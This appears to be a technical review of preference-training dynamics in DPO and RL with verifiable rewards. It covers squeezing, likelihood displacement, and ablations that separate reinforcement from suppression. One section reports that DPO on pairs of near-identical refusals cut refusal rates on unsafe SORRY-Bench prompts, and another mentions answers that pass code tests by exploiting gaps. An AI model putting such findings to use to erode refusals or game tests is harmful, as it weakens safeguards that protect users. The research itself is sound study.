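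Responses sampled from the reference model lose log-probability on average once the trained model differs from the reference, whatever the training method. Developers often create the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses, which makes those responses typical of it. In a summarisation experiment with Pythia 2.8B, the chosen responses' implicit rewards fell when DPO followed such fine-tuning and stayed above zero when it did not. The paper concludes that chosen responses should become less likely. That conclusion is exact only if the reference model reproduces the distribution of chosen responses, and ordinary fine-tuning only approximates it.

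The identity also means that when both responses are sampled from the reference model, a larger fall in the log-probability of the rejected ones is not evidence that suppression contributed more. Suppose the evaluator draws two ordinary samples from that model for each held-out prompt and has a judge label them chosen and rejected. The identity applies to the two samples together, so their average changes must add up to zero or less. If the chosen responses gain 3 on average, the rejected ones must lose at least 3, even if training only reinforced good answers. This limit doesn't apply to off-policy pairs, which is why SFT can raise the probability of both responses in a dataset such as HH-RLHF.

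### Where the probability goes

When chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, Ren and Sutherland expect most of the lost probability to go to the answer that was already most likely, through the squeezing effect. They prove that in a simple classifier that normalises its outputs as a language model does, suppressing an answer always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other answer. The remaining answers tend to lose probability too, especially when the suppressed answer was already improbable and the distribution was concentrated on one answer.

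Other answers can lose much more probability than the suppressed answer had. If the four-answer example had started with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, one suppression step on the last answer would raise the first to 0.958 and cut the second to 0.023. The last answer started with only 0.01, so most of the first answer's gain would come from answers that nobody had marked as bad.

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in language models by tracking the most likely token at every position of the chosen response. The combined log-probability of these tokens rose from -113 to -63 over eight passes through the data with DPO. In the same model, SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen responses only from about -130 to -90. The model scored each position given the preceding words of the chosen response, so the result shows that probability became more concentrated on favoured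 tokens, but it does not show what complete answers the model would write. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

As a remedy, they also tested fine-tuning on both the chosen and rejected responses before running DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely at first, so suppressing them later squeezes the distribution less. Before DPO, the model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned only on chosen responses, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. The extra fine-tuning also gave the model more text to learn from, so reduced squeezing may not explain the whole improvement.

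Whether displacement does harm depends on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues call it benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They found both kinds in single-token experiments. Each run trained the model on one preference for one prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement. The probabilities below show the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

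| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | A variant of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
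| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The variants differ only in capitalisation or a leading space, so the steepest fall in Llama-3-8B was harmless. "Yes" lost almost all its probability, but other ways of writing "yes" gained. The size of a fall in the chosen curve does not indicate how much damage it does, since the smaller fall in the last row was worse. Some of that probability went to answers with the opposite meaning.

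These runs also show that displacement differs from squeezing. In most of them, the chosen token started as the most likely one, so squeezing alone would have raised its probability. The probability fell because the chosen token's vector was similar to the rejected token's. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats the two terms as synonyms, which hides this difference.

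### When displacement made models less safe

Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment shows the same problem in a realistic setting. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each write two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or non-refusal. Refusals counted as better, and a separate ranking model broke ties. On the training prompts, DPO more than halved Llama's refusal rate and reduced Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models also refused less often on held-out prompts.

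This happened because both responses in the pair were refusals for more than 70% of prompts, so training mostly suppressed one refusal in favour of a very similar one. Refusal rates fell both when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals and when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals.

The filtering that prevented the fall kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. Most of these pairs contained one refusal and one non-refusal, and training on them raised the refusal rate. A smaller dataset usually means fewer updates, which could explain a smaller fall but not a rise. The filtered run still used suppression and made models safer, so a developer who saw only the original run might wrongly conclude that suppression makes models less safe.

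### Four combinations of on-policy and off-policy responses

The refusal pairs came from the models themselves, so on-policy data does not prevent displacement, though it may make it milder. Ren and Sutherland expect less squeezing when the model would plausibly write the rejected responses, and Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested this with real models in *3D-Properties*.

"3D-Properties" attributes three tendencies to DPO: the probability of rejected responses drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing them, and probability disperses to responses outside the dataset. The paper's mathematical argument for the first two is weaker than it looks because it differentiates the loss with respect to probabilities, and the derivative for the rejected response grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. The DPO update shows that the derivatives with respect to the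 log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses are equal in size. The paper's appendix likewise finds that the gradients for individual tokens are on the same scale. The experiments are more informative.

Yan and colleagues trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using about 5,800 pairs. On-policy responses came from the 33B model, so they are only approximately on-policy for the 13B model. Off-policy chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions, and off-policy rejected responses came from a weaker Qwen model. GPT-4 graded answers to 3,072 problems from two test sets, and the score is the percentage graded as fully correct in both result and working. Before training, the 13B model scored 32.2% and the 33B model scored 44.5%.

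| Chosen / rejected | 13B: change in chosen | 13B: change in rejected | 13B: score | 33B: change in chosen | 33B: change in rejected | 33B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy / on-policy | -0.050 | -0.059 | 37.1% | -0.003 | -0.004 | 47.5% |
| Off-policy / on-policy | +0.051 | -0.306 | 32.9% | +0.158 | -0.073 | 44.2% |
| On-policy / off-policy | +0.068 | -0.174 | 28.3% | +0.002 | -0.313 | 44.5% |
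| Off-policy / off-policy | +0.085 | -0.116 | 26.8% | +0.057 | -0.078 | 46.6% |

The changes are in average log-probability per token. Chosen responses became less likely only when both responses were on-policy, and that combination scored highest at both model sizes. In the 13B model, the more likely the chosen responses became, the lower the score. The log-probability of chosen responses can therefore fall while the model improves, or rise while its score drops by more than five points.

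Yan and colleagues credit the success of on-policy pairs to the slow decline in the rejected responses' log-probabilities. This explanation fits the best-scoring combination at each model size, but not the ranking of the other three. When both responses were off-policy, the 13B model had the second-slowest decline but the worst score. The four combinations also differ in the quality of the solutions and in how easily the model can tell the two responses apart, so the log-probabilities alone can't show which difference affected the scores.

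### Loss changes that protect the chosen response

Much of the work in 2024 treated the falling chosen curve as the fault to repair. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed that year, adds a penalty whenever a chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. In the form given by Yuan and colleagues, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(m - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\ \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_c) - \ell_\theta(y_c)\big)\Big)$$

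where $m$ is the ordinary DPO margin and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. While the penalty is active, the reinforcement term has a coefficient of $\beta + \lambda$ and the suppression term still has $\beta$. If $\lambda = \beta$ in the numerical example above, the chosen log-probability would rise by 3.2 instead of falling by 0.8. But the rejected one would also rise, by 0.6, because stronger reinforcement pulls it up too. (The penalty also raises the weight that both terms share, which this calculation leaves out.) Protecting the chosen response can therefore weaken the suppression of the rejected one, even when the suppression term has not changed.

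Other methods reduce the influence of the rejected response. DPO-Shift, from 2025, multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor below one. Flex-DPO, from Yan and colleagues, uses separate values of $\beta$ for the two responses, which has much the same effect. Bounded-DPO, which Cho and colleagues introduced in *Rethinking DPO*, limits how much the rejected response can contribute to the loss, so that lowering its probability further stops helping. A simpler option, as in ORPO, is to add an ordinary SFT loss on the chosen responses.

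In Yuan and colleagues' runs, chosen responses consistently gained log-probability under DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty, and under three methods with an SFT term. The evidence that this improves scores is much weaker. On the MATH problems, Yan and colleagues' 33B model scored 29.9% with DPO, 30.1% with Flex-DPO, and 29.3% with SLiC, one of the methods with an SFT term. With 2,000 questions, sampling error alone is about one percentage point, so these differences are too small to show which method is better. On poem writing, weakening the suppression of rejected responses helped only up to a point. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.1 for chosen responses, results peaked when $\beta$ for rejected responses was about 0.08 and declined at lower values. Yan and colleagues suspect that very weak suppression makes DPO behave like SFT and generalise less well.

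Shi and colleagues tested the assumption behind these repairs more directly by adding an SFT loss to DPO at several strengths. Answer quality barely changed when the added loss had little effect on the probability of chosen responses, and it did not reliably improve when the loss raised that probability. The best results tended to occur at middling probabilities, not where chosen responses were most likely and rejected ones least likely. Models that gave chosen responses a higher probability did better on two tests of factual recall, while somewhat lower probabilities went with more varied output and better answers to open-ended prompts. Raising the probability of chosen responses therefore seems a reasonable aim when they contain facts or exact solutions that the model should reproduce, but in general that probability is a poor substitute for measuring the quality of the answers.

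Shi and colleagues also found an easily logged warning sign in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is high when the model spreads probability evenly among them. In DPO and IPO runs, this entropy rose at first and then began to fall, often at about the point where answer quality peaked. They interpret this to mean that early training shifts probability away from a few favoured tokens, and that later training concentrates it on tokens that people do not prefer.

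Since 2024, attention has shifted from whether the log-probability of chosen responses falls to the more useful question of which pairs and tokens pull it down. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones but whose gradients remain too large. Ren's 2025 thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends the analysis to GRPO, where correct answers may gain little probability or lose some because wrong answers share tokens with them. Its remedy is to stop penalising the tokens in wrong answers whose suppression does this harm, which improved average results on mathematics benchmarks for several Qwen2.5 models.

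### What the curves can rule out

An evaluator can use the log to rule out some explanations for a gain. If chosen responses lost total log-probability on both training and held-out prompts, the gain did not come from the model reproducing those responses more often. Similarly, a rise in the probability of rejected responses rules out the explanation that the model gives them less often. To test whether training removed a frequent error, the evaluator also needs generated text. Any particular long response is improbable, so a very low log-probability for a rejected response does not show that the model rarely makes the mistake it contains. The evaluator has to count the mistake in fresh samples from both the starting model and the trained one. If it was already rare in the starting model, removing it cannot explain a large gain.

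A falling chosen curve doesn't rule out reinforcement as a cause. In the numerical example, the chosen log-probability fell by 0.8 because reinforcement added 4 and suppression removed 4.8. The same changes in both responses' log-probabilities would also result from reinforcement adding only 0.2, suppression removing 1.0, and a rejected gradient with a squared length of 5.2. Without the suppression term, the same step would raise the chosen log-probability by 4 in the first case and by 0.2 in the second. The logs are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from them which case applies.

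If a chosen response's log-probability falls less than those of its paraphrases, the response is probably receiving some reinforcement. But this comparison doesn't show whether the score depends on that reinforcement. To find out, a developer has to train again without one of the two signals.

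## Training with only one of the two signals

The complete version of this test compares four conditions with the same starting model and preference pairs: no training, reinforcement only, suppression only, and both. Many developers would only compare using both signals with reinforcement alone. That shows what suppression adds to reinforcement, but not what suppression does by itself or how much the effect of each signal depends on the other.

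### One loss for the four runs

A developer can train all four versions with one loss that has a separate coefficient for each signal:

$$\mathcal{L}_{a,b} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\beta\,\big(a\,\ell_\theta(y_c) - b\,\ell_\theta(y_r)\big)\Big], \qquad w = \text{sg}\big[\sigma(-m)\big]$$

Here $a$ scales reinforcement, $b$ scales suppression, and $w$ is DPO's pair weight. The stop-gradient operator sg makes the training software treat $w$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. With $a = b = 1$, every update is identical to DPO's. Setting $b = 0$ leaves only reinforcement, and $a = 0$ leaves only suppression.

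The stop-gradient matters because the weight depends on the log-probabilities of both responses. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that the weight's derivative with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$. If gradients flow through the weight, a run with $b = 0$, which is meant only to reinforce chosen responses, still pushes down the rejected response, because shrinking the weight also reduces the loss. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the chosen response has a log-probability of -120. At the start of training, the suppression through the weight has a coefficient of $0.1^2 \times 120 \times 0.25 = 0.30$, six times the suppression coefficient of 0.05 in ordinary DPO.

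Removing one implicit reward from the margin in DPO's loss avoids this leak, but it also changes the weight. Without the rejected term, the weight depends only on how much the chosen response's probability has risen, so the run differs from DPO in both the missing term and the weighting.

Even with the stop-gradient, the developer has to choose how to set the weight. If it is computed from each run's own margin, the signals differ in strength between runs. Reinforcement alone tends to raise the probability of both responses, so the margin may stay near 0 and the weight near 0.50. In the joint run, the weight falls to 0.12 once the margin reaches 2, making reinforcement about four times weaker than at a weight of 0.50. A constant weight of 0.50 removes that difference, but suppression then no longer weakens as the margin grows. The developer can also record each pair's weight at every step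 of the joint run and reuse those values in the single-signal runs. This suits attribution best because each signal then has the same strength and timing as in the run that produced the gain. Computing the weight from each run's own margin is better for predicting the effect of deleting a term from an existing recipe.

Dropping a signal also changes how training treats an opening that both responses share, because the two signals no longer cancel there. Reinforcement alone raises the opening's probability. This could help when the shared words are correct but start out too improbable, since, as *TAB-PO* (2026) points out, DPO does not directly raise their probability. Suppression alone lowers the opening's probability, even if every word in it is correct. It can therefore do damage that suppression never does within DPO, unless the developer excludes the shared opening from the loss in all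 runs.

### Steps, update size or distance

The same number of training steps can change the parameters by different amounts. In the earlier example, the chosen gradient had length 2, the rejected gradient had length 3, and their dot product was 4.8. The joint update has length $\sqrt{4 + 9 - 9.6} \approx 1.8$, shorter than either signal's own update, because the parts the two gradients share cancel. At the same learning rate, both single-signal runs would therefore move the parameters further per step than the joint run. Adam, the usual optimiser, reduces this difference by rescaling updates. A developer can also scale the updates to equal length directly.

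Alternatively, the developer can save many checkpoints and compare runs at the same KL divergence from the reference model. This shows which signal produces the larger gain for the same change in behaviour. But if suppression helps partly by moving the model further, holding the distance equal removes part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. A good report includes both scores at equal steps and a plot of score against KL divergence, because they measure different things. Each run may also need its own learning rate, since settings tuned for joint training can put the single-signal runs at a disadvantage.

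### Why suppression alone can ruin a model

The gradient on a token's logit has magnitude one minus the token's probability, so it shrinks as training makes a chosen response more likely and grows as training makes a rejected response less likely. The log-probability of a rejected response can therefore keep falling for as long as training continues.

*InfoPO* (2025) attributes the problem to a gradient that becomes extremely large as the rejected response's probability nears zero. This explanation has the same weakness as the argument in "3D-Properties", because the gradient with respect to the logits stays bounded, although it doesn't go to zero.

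DPO's weight slows the fall, but it depends on the margin between the two responses, not on how far their probabilities have fallen. Suppose the rejected response has lost 50 in log-probability and the chosen response has not changed. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 5 and the weight is below 0.01. If the chosen response has also lost 45, the margin is only 0.5 and the weight is 0.38, so suppression continues at three quarters of its initial strength while both responses become extremely unlikely. In a suppression-only run, nothing directly raises the chosen response's probability again. A very low score in this run shows that suppression alone does not work with that data and those settings, but it does not show that suppression is harmful when combined with reinforcement.

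Methods designed only for suppression include limits on how strongly they suppress. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, consider tasks where a program can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right, such as code checked against an incomplete set of tests. They suppress answers that fail and treat the rest as unlabelled, because some pass only by exploiting gaps in the tests. Their loss measures suppression relative to a reference model, and they scale each update by the share of sampled answers that did not fail. This keeps updates small when nearly all the answers fail and good alternatives are scarce. The method improved pass@k over their baselines on code, logic and mathematics.

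### Main effects, interaction and the Shapley split

Suppose the four runs produce the following win rates, in per cent, against a fixed competitor. The figures are invented.

| | Without suppression | With suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Without reinforcement | 20 | 14 |
| With reinforcement | 32 | 40 |

Adding suppression changes the win rate by -6 points alone and by +8 beside reinforcement. Adding reinforcement changes it by +12 alone and by +26 beside suppression. The interaction is the part of the joint gain that the two separate gains do not explain:

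$$40 - 32 - 14 + 20 = 14$$

A signal's main effect is the average of its effect without the other signal and its effect with it. The main effect is 19 for reinforcement and 1 for suppression.

The Shapley split, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, adds the components one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes. Two signals can be added in only two orders, so the Shapley shares equal the main effects. Each share is the gain from training with that signal alone plus half of the interaction, which gives 12 + 7 = 19 for reinforcement and -6 + 7 = 1 for suppression. The shares therefore always add up to the total gain, here 20.

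From these shares, a developer could correctly report that 95% of the gain came from reinforcement. Removing suppression would still lose 8 of the 20 points, though a reader might infer from the 95% figure that it is almost dispensable. Suppose instead that the win rates had been 20 without training, 39 with reinforcement, 21 with suppression and 40 with both. The shares would again be 19 and 1, but there would be no interaction and removing suppression would reduce the gain by only 1 point, so the practical advice would be different despite the same 95% figure.

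A small share is also unreliable. If each win rate comes from 1,000 independent comparisons, the standard error of suppression's share is about 1.4 points, so a share of 1 point is indistinguishable from zero. The interaction is five times its standard error of about 2.7 points. Differences between repeated training runs would add to both errors. The share's sign can also depend on the scale. In log-odds, a common scale for win rates, suppression's share is about -4% of the gain. The two separate effects, -6 and +8, keep their signs on any scale that preserves the order of the scores. Reporting all four scores is therefore more informative than reporting the split alone.

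### Adding suppression to reinforcement

The most direct early evidence comes from Tajwar and colleagues, who compared methods with and without a negative gradient. Their cleanest test was a bandit problem, in which a model gives a response and immediately receives a reward. Each response had ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the researchers knew the exact reward. The reinforcement-only run used best-of-N training on a fixed dataset, and the joint run added a term that lowers the likelihood of dispreferred responses.

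The added term raised the reward significantly, whether the best responses were rare or common under the starting model, and brought best-of-N close to IPO. Runs with a negative gradient also moved further from the starting model, which may explain part of their benefit after the same number of training steps. When the best responses were rare, however, IPO also had a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence. When they were common, IPO's advantage over the best method without suppression was smaller, and in a simpler version with one-token responses, best-of-N beat IPO.

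Tests on language models with rewards based on length followed the same pattern. DPO clearly beat SFT trained on the chosen responses when the shortest responses were best, because the starting model seldom wrote them. The two methods performed about equally when the best length was the dataset's average, which the model already tended to produce.

Tajwar and colleagues then used two ordinary preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm, they trained Pythia-1.4B on pairs labelled by a reward model. On UltraFeedback, they trained a Mistral 7B model on responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and scored its answers with a separate reward model. In both cases, DPO improved on the starting model much more than SFT did. DPO made both chosen and rejected responses less likely on AlpacaFarm, but on UltraFeedback it made chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. The researchers suggest that the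 UltraFeedback responses differ more in meaning because they come from models of different ability. SFT made both kinds of response more likely on both datasets. Suppression may therefore have helped whether or not the chosen responses became more likely.

Comparing DPO with SFT does not isolate the effect of suppression, because DPO also uses a reference model and gives less weight to pairs the model already ranks well. The bandit experiment avoids much of this problem, but it has no suppression-only run, so it can't be used to estimate the interaction between reinforcement and suppression.

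The paper's theory gives a narrower result than the experiments might suggest. For any model, there is provably some dataset on which a suppression term widens the margin at least as much as reinforcement alone. The chosen response also gains at least as much probability if the average dot product of the chosen and rejected gradients is zero or negative. Ordinary preference data often fails that condition. In both of the paper's full-scale experiments, SFT on the chosen responses also raised the probability of the rejected ones, as a positive dot product would. The researchers add that suppression raises the chosen response's probability only if the rejected response differs enough from it, the model has enough capacity, and the reference model is suitable.

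### Positive-only and negative-only reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes the two signals easier to separate. A program marks each sampled answer as correct or incorrect, and the developer can leave either group out of the update. Zhu and colleagues did this on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, sampling eight answers per problem at each round. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with up to 256 attempts per problem:

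| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Positive only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Negative only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, reinforcement at one tenth | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Reinforcement alone raised pass@1 on MATH by 10.9 points, suppression alone by 12.5, and GRPO, the joint run, by 13.1. The interaction is -10.3 points, opposite in sign to the one in the invented example. Either signal can largely replace the other, because each alone produces most of the joint gain. The Shapley shares are 5.75 points for reinforcement and 7.35 for suppression, although removing suppression would lower the joint gain by only 2.2 points and removing reinforcement by 0.6.

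The attribution for the same models changes at 256 attempts. Reinforcement alone lowered the MATH score by 5.7 points, suppression alone left it unchanged, and adding suppression to reinforcement recovered 4.3 points. On MATH, the positive-only model was already below the untrained one at four attempts. Its entropy dropped quickly during training, while that of the negative-only model stayed close to its starting level. The AIME figures at 256 attempts deserve less weight because the test has only 30 problems, so the difference between 46.7 and 53.3 is two problems.

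GRPO penalizes moving away from the reference model and rescales rewards within each group of answers. The positive-only and negative-only runs do neither, so GRPO is not exactly their sum. These differences matter most for small effects, such as the 0.6 points gained by adding reinforcement to suppression.

Qwen3-4B's high score after negative-only training also seems to reflect an ability the model already had. The model has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and a non-thinking mode. Without further training, it solved 94.5% of MATH problems on the first attempt in thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it in non-thinking mode, where negative-only training raised its score to 94.0%. Positive-only training did not make the ability available in that mode, and it made pass@k on MATH significantly worse.

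Performance also fell noticeably after hundreds of steps of training with suppression alone, but not when the researchers kept reinforcement at a tenth of its usual strength. Training may therefore need at least weak reinforcement to stay stable, although the pass@1 scores suggest that reinforcement contributes little.

### Later studies that qualify the result

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) also trained three models on each signal separately and on both together, for 300 steps. The joint run used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, either signal alone raised the training reward, but by less than both together. Negative-only training matched DAPO at 32 attempts.

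The other two models needed both signals. On Qwen3-8B-Base, which had no instruction tuning, positive-only training taught the model to guess answers without working them out. Negative-only training made the reward fluctuate without steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already been trained on a stronger model's long solutions, training with either signal alone reduced performance, but training with both improved it. The interaction between the signals in that model must be larger than the total gain, because it also offsets the two losses.

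Part of the damage from suppression may come from the software. Reinforcement learning systems commonly use one program to generate answers and another to train the model, and the two compute slightly different token probabilities. Tang, Zhan and colleagues found that training on wrong answers widened this mismatch, and that giving those answers more weight widened it further.

They also varied the strength of each signal from a fifth to five times its normal value on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training depended mainly on the ratio of the two weights, and doubling reinforcement had much the same effect as halving suppression. This is roughly what one would expect, because their optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels changes in the overall size of the gradient. Weighting suppression twice as heavily as reinforcement gave the best validation results. In a separate comparison, the method of Zhu and colleagues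 with weakened reinforcement averaged higher than both GRPO and DAPO on all three models. Removing reinforcement was harmful in two of these models, but reducing it helped in all three, so the effect of removing a signal doesn't show whether its current strength is right.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, provide a full four-run comparison. They computed the usual GRPO update weights from all sampled answers before removing the correct or incorrect ones, which preserves each signal's strength. For example, if two of eight answers are correct, GRPO gives each correct answer three times the weight of each wrong one, so both groups have the same total weight. If they had removed one group first, the remaining rewards would all be equal and the weights would be zero.

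The table gives first-attempt scores for two distilled models. The broader average covers four tests outside the training domain.

| Training | 1.5B: AIME24 | 1.5B: broader average | 7B: AIME24 | 7B: broader average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.80 | 41.32 | 55.31 | 59.84 |
| Positive only | 34.01 | 44.07 | 49.17 | 61.32 |
| Negative only | 34.95 | 46.10 | 54.90 | 64.67 |
| Both | 36.35 | 44.92 | 54.43 | 64.69 |

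On the 7B model's broader average, adding reinforcement to suppression raised the score by 0.02 points, whereas adding suppression to reinforcement raised it by 3.37. Suppression therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain from using both. For the 1.5B model on AIME24, the two signals partly substitute for each other, as they do in the MATH results. Reinforcement alone gained 5.21 points, suppression alone gained 6.15, and both together gained 7.55.

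Negative-only training's lead on AIME24 disappeared for the 1.5B model when Mu and colleagues corrected a length bias in GRPO. GRPO penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones, which encourages longer answers when training uses only wrong ones. After the correction, the model scored 33.18 with negative-only training and 33.65 with positive-only training, a negligible difference. They conclude that their findings hold, and both methods did still score well above the untrained model.

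The two studies disagree about the same 7B distilled model. Tang, Zhan and colleagues found that negative-only training damaged it, but Mu and colleagues found that negative-only training worked as well as joint training. The studies differed in several settings, including the training problems, the maximum answer length and how they removed a signal. The difference in checkpoint selection could matter most. Mu and colleagues trained each version until its performance levelled off and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, whereas Tang, Zhan and colleagues followed the decline as training continued. A run that improved and later collapsed would therefore look successful in Mu and colleagues' study but harmful in Tang, Zhan and colleagues' study.

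### Why on-policy results may not carry over to fixed pairs

On-policy training limits suppression in ways that training on a fixed dataset does not. Training can suppress a mistake only after the model produces it, so the average push against each wrong answer is proportional to how often the model still gives it. In Zhu and colleagues' runs, a clipping rule also stopped the push against a token once its probability had fallen by 20% since the last round of sampling. With fixed pairs, the model trains on the same rejected response on every pass through the data, even if it would no longer write that response.

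Fresh samples also show where the freed probability goes. If suppressing one error makes another more common, the second error appears in later samples and training suppresses it too. Training on a fixed dataset lacks this correction. Fresh samples make recovery possible but do not guarantee it, as the garbled text from Qwen3-8B-Base shows.

The labels also differ. A verifier marks an answer as wrong regardless of the other answers, whereas a rejected response is only worse than its partner and may be good, so suppressing it could remove useful behaviour. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues point out that a reward model's score for the same answer can, after the usual normalisation, be positive in a weak batch and negative in a strong one.

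Experiments with fixed data have produced less consistent results. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* used 66,208 stored answers to 2,069 problems, sampled from a 14-billion-parameter distilled model. The starting model averaged 66.09 on four mathematics and coding tests. Fine-tuning on only the correct answers lowered the average to 64.64. DPO, which used both correct and wrong answers, lowered it to 65.83, so including suppression was not enough by itself to improve the model. Four other methods that used wrong answers scored between 66.61 and 68.45, and the best of them reduced the penalty on correct-looking steps within wrong answers. The positive-only run also had three times the peak learning rate of the others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the missing signal.

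The source of the rejected responses matters too. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) applied DPO to three models already trained with reinforcement learning, using each model's own correct answers as the chosen responses. Of the sources they tried for rejected responses, only a model trained to write plausible but wrong solutions improved all three. The suppression term was the same each time, so a four-run comparison on one set of pairs measures the effect of suppressing those particular rejected responses.

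## Changing the chosen or the rejected answers while keeping the other fixed

The effect of suppression depends on which responses training suppresses, so a developer can also keep the loss the same and change only the chosen or only the rejected responses. Pan and colleagues did this in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. Scores rose steeply with the quality of the chosen responses and only slightly as the rejected ones got worse. This doesn't show that reinforcement produced the gain and suppression hardly mattered, because the experiment varies the data rather than the two terms of the loss.

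### Five quality tiers per prompt

Pan and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a crowdsourced set of conversations. For each prompt they gathered five responses, scored them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, and labelled them best, high, medium, low and worst. Each DPO run made two passes through the data with $\beta = 0.1$, and each reported score is an average of three runs.

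One series always used the best response as the chosen one and varied the tier of the rejected one, while the other always used the worst response as the rejected one and varied the tier of the chosen one. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 questions with a fixed competitor's. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers. The starting model scored 12.7%.

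| Chosen / rejected | Mean reward on UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback: win rate | Open Assistant 2: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best / high | -0.93 / -3.22 | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| Best / medium | -0.93 / -4.18 | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best / low | -0.93 / -4.90 | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best / worst | -0.93 / -8.54 | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| High / worst | -3.22 / -8.54 | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium / worst | -4.18 / -8.54 | 26.7 | 17.0 |
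| Low / worst | -4.90 / -8.54 | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On UltraFeedback, lowering the mean reward of the rejected responses by 5.3 points increased the win rate by 2.9 points, while raising the mean reward of the chosen responses by 4.0 points increased it by 10.7 points. Per point of reward, changing the chosen responses had about five times the effect.

The difference is much smaller on other tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the UltraFeedback scores spanned 1.8 points whether the chosen or the rejected tier varied. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, they spanned 1.6 points when the chosen tier varied and 1.4 when the rejected tier did. Pan and colleagues describe a steady climb with chosen quality on every benchmark, but the GSM8K and IFEval scores both dipped between the low and medium tiers. The evidence that chosen answers matter more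 therefore comes mainly from AlpacaEval and, to a lesser extent, TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

Even the low/worst pairs raised the win rate by 13.1 points, more than half of the 23.8-point gain from the best/worst pairs. Neither series shows whether that 13.1-point gain came from reinforcing the chosen answers or suppressing the rejected ones.

### Separating quality from the gap

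Changing only the chosen tier also changes the gap between the two responses. On UltraFeedback, the mean gap grew from 3.6 reward points with low chosen responses to 7.6 with the best ones. To separate the two, Pan and colleagues built six more datasets from UltraFeedback's original responses:

| Mean reward, chosen | Mean reward, rejected | Gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| -2.98 | -6.53 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
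| -2.98 | -4.90 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| -3.56 | -8.08 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| -3.56 | -4.90 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| -5.15 | -8.61 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| -6.59 | -8.08 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

With the same chosen responses, worse rejected ones added 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. When the gap between chosen and rejected responses was nearly constant, better chosen responses added 8.7 points if the gap was wide and 7.1 if it was narrow. The paper also attributes gains of 4.6 and 3.0 points to a wider gap at constant chosen quality, but the chosen responses in those comparisons differ by 0.6 and 1.4 reward points, so these figures mix the effects of the gap and of chosen quality.

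The gap equals chosen quality minus rejected quality, so a developer cannot vary it independently as a third cause. Suppose the score is roughly $a + b\,q_c - c\,q_r$, where $q_c$ and $q_r$ are the qualities of the chosen and rejected responses. Raising both by one point leaves the gap unchanged and changes the score by $b - c$. If worse rejected responses help, $c$ is positive and this comparison understates $b$, the effect of chosen quality.

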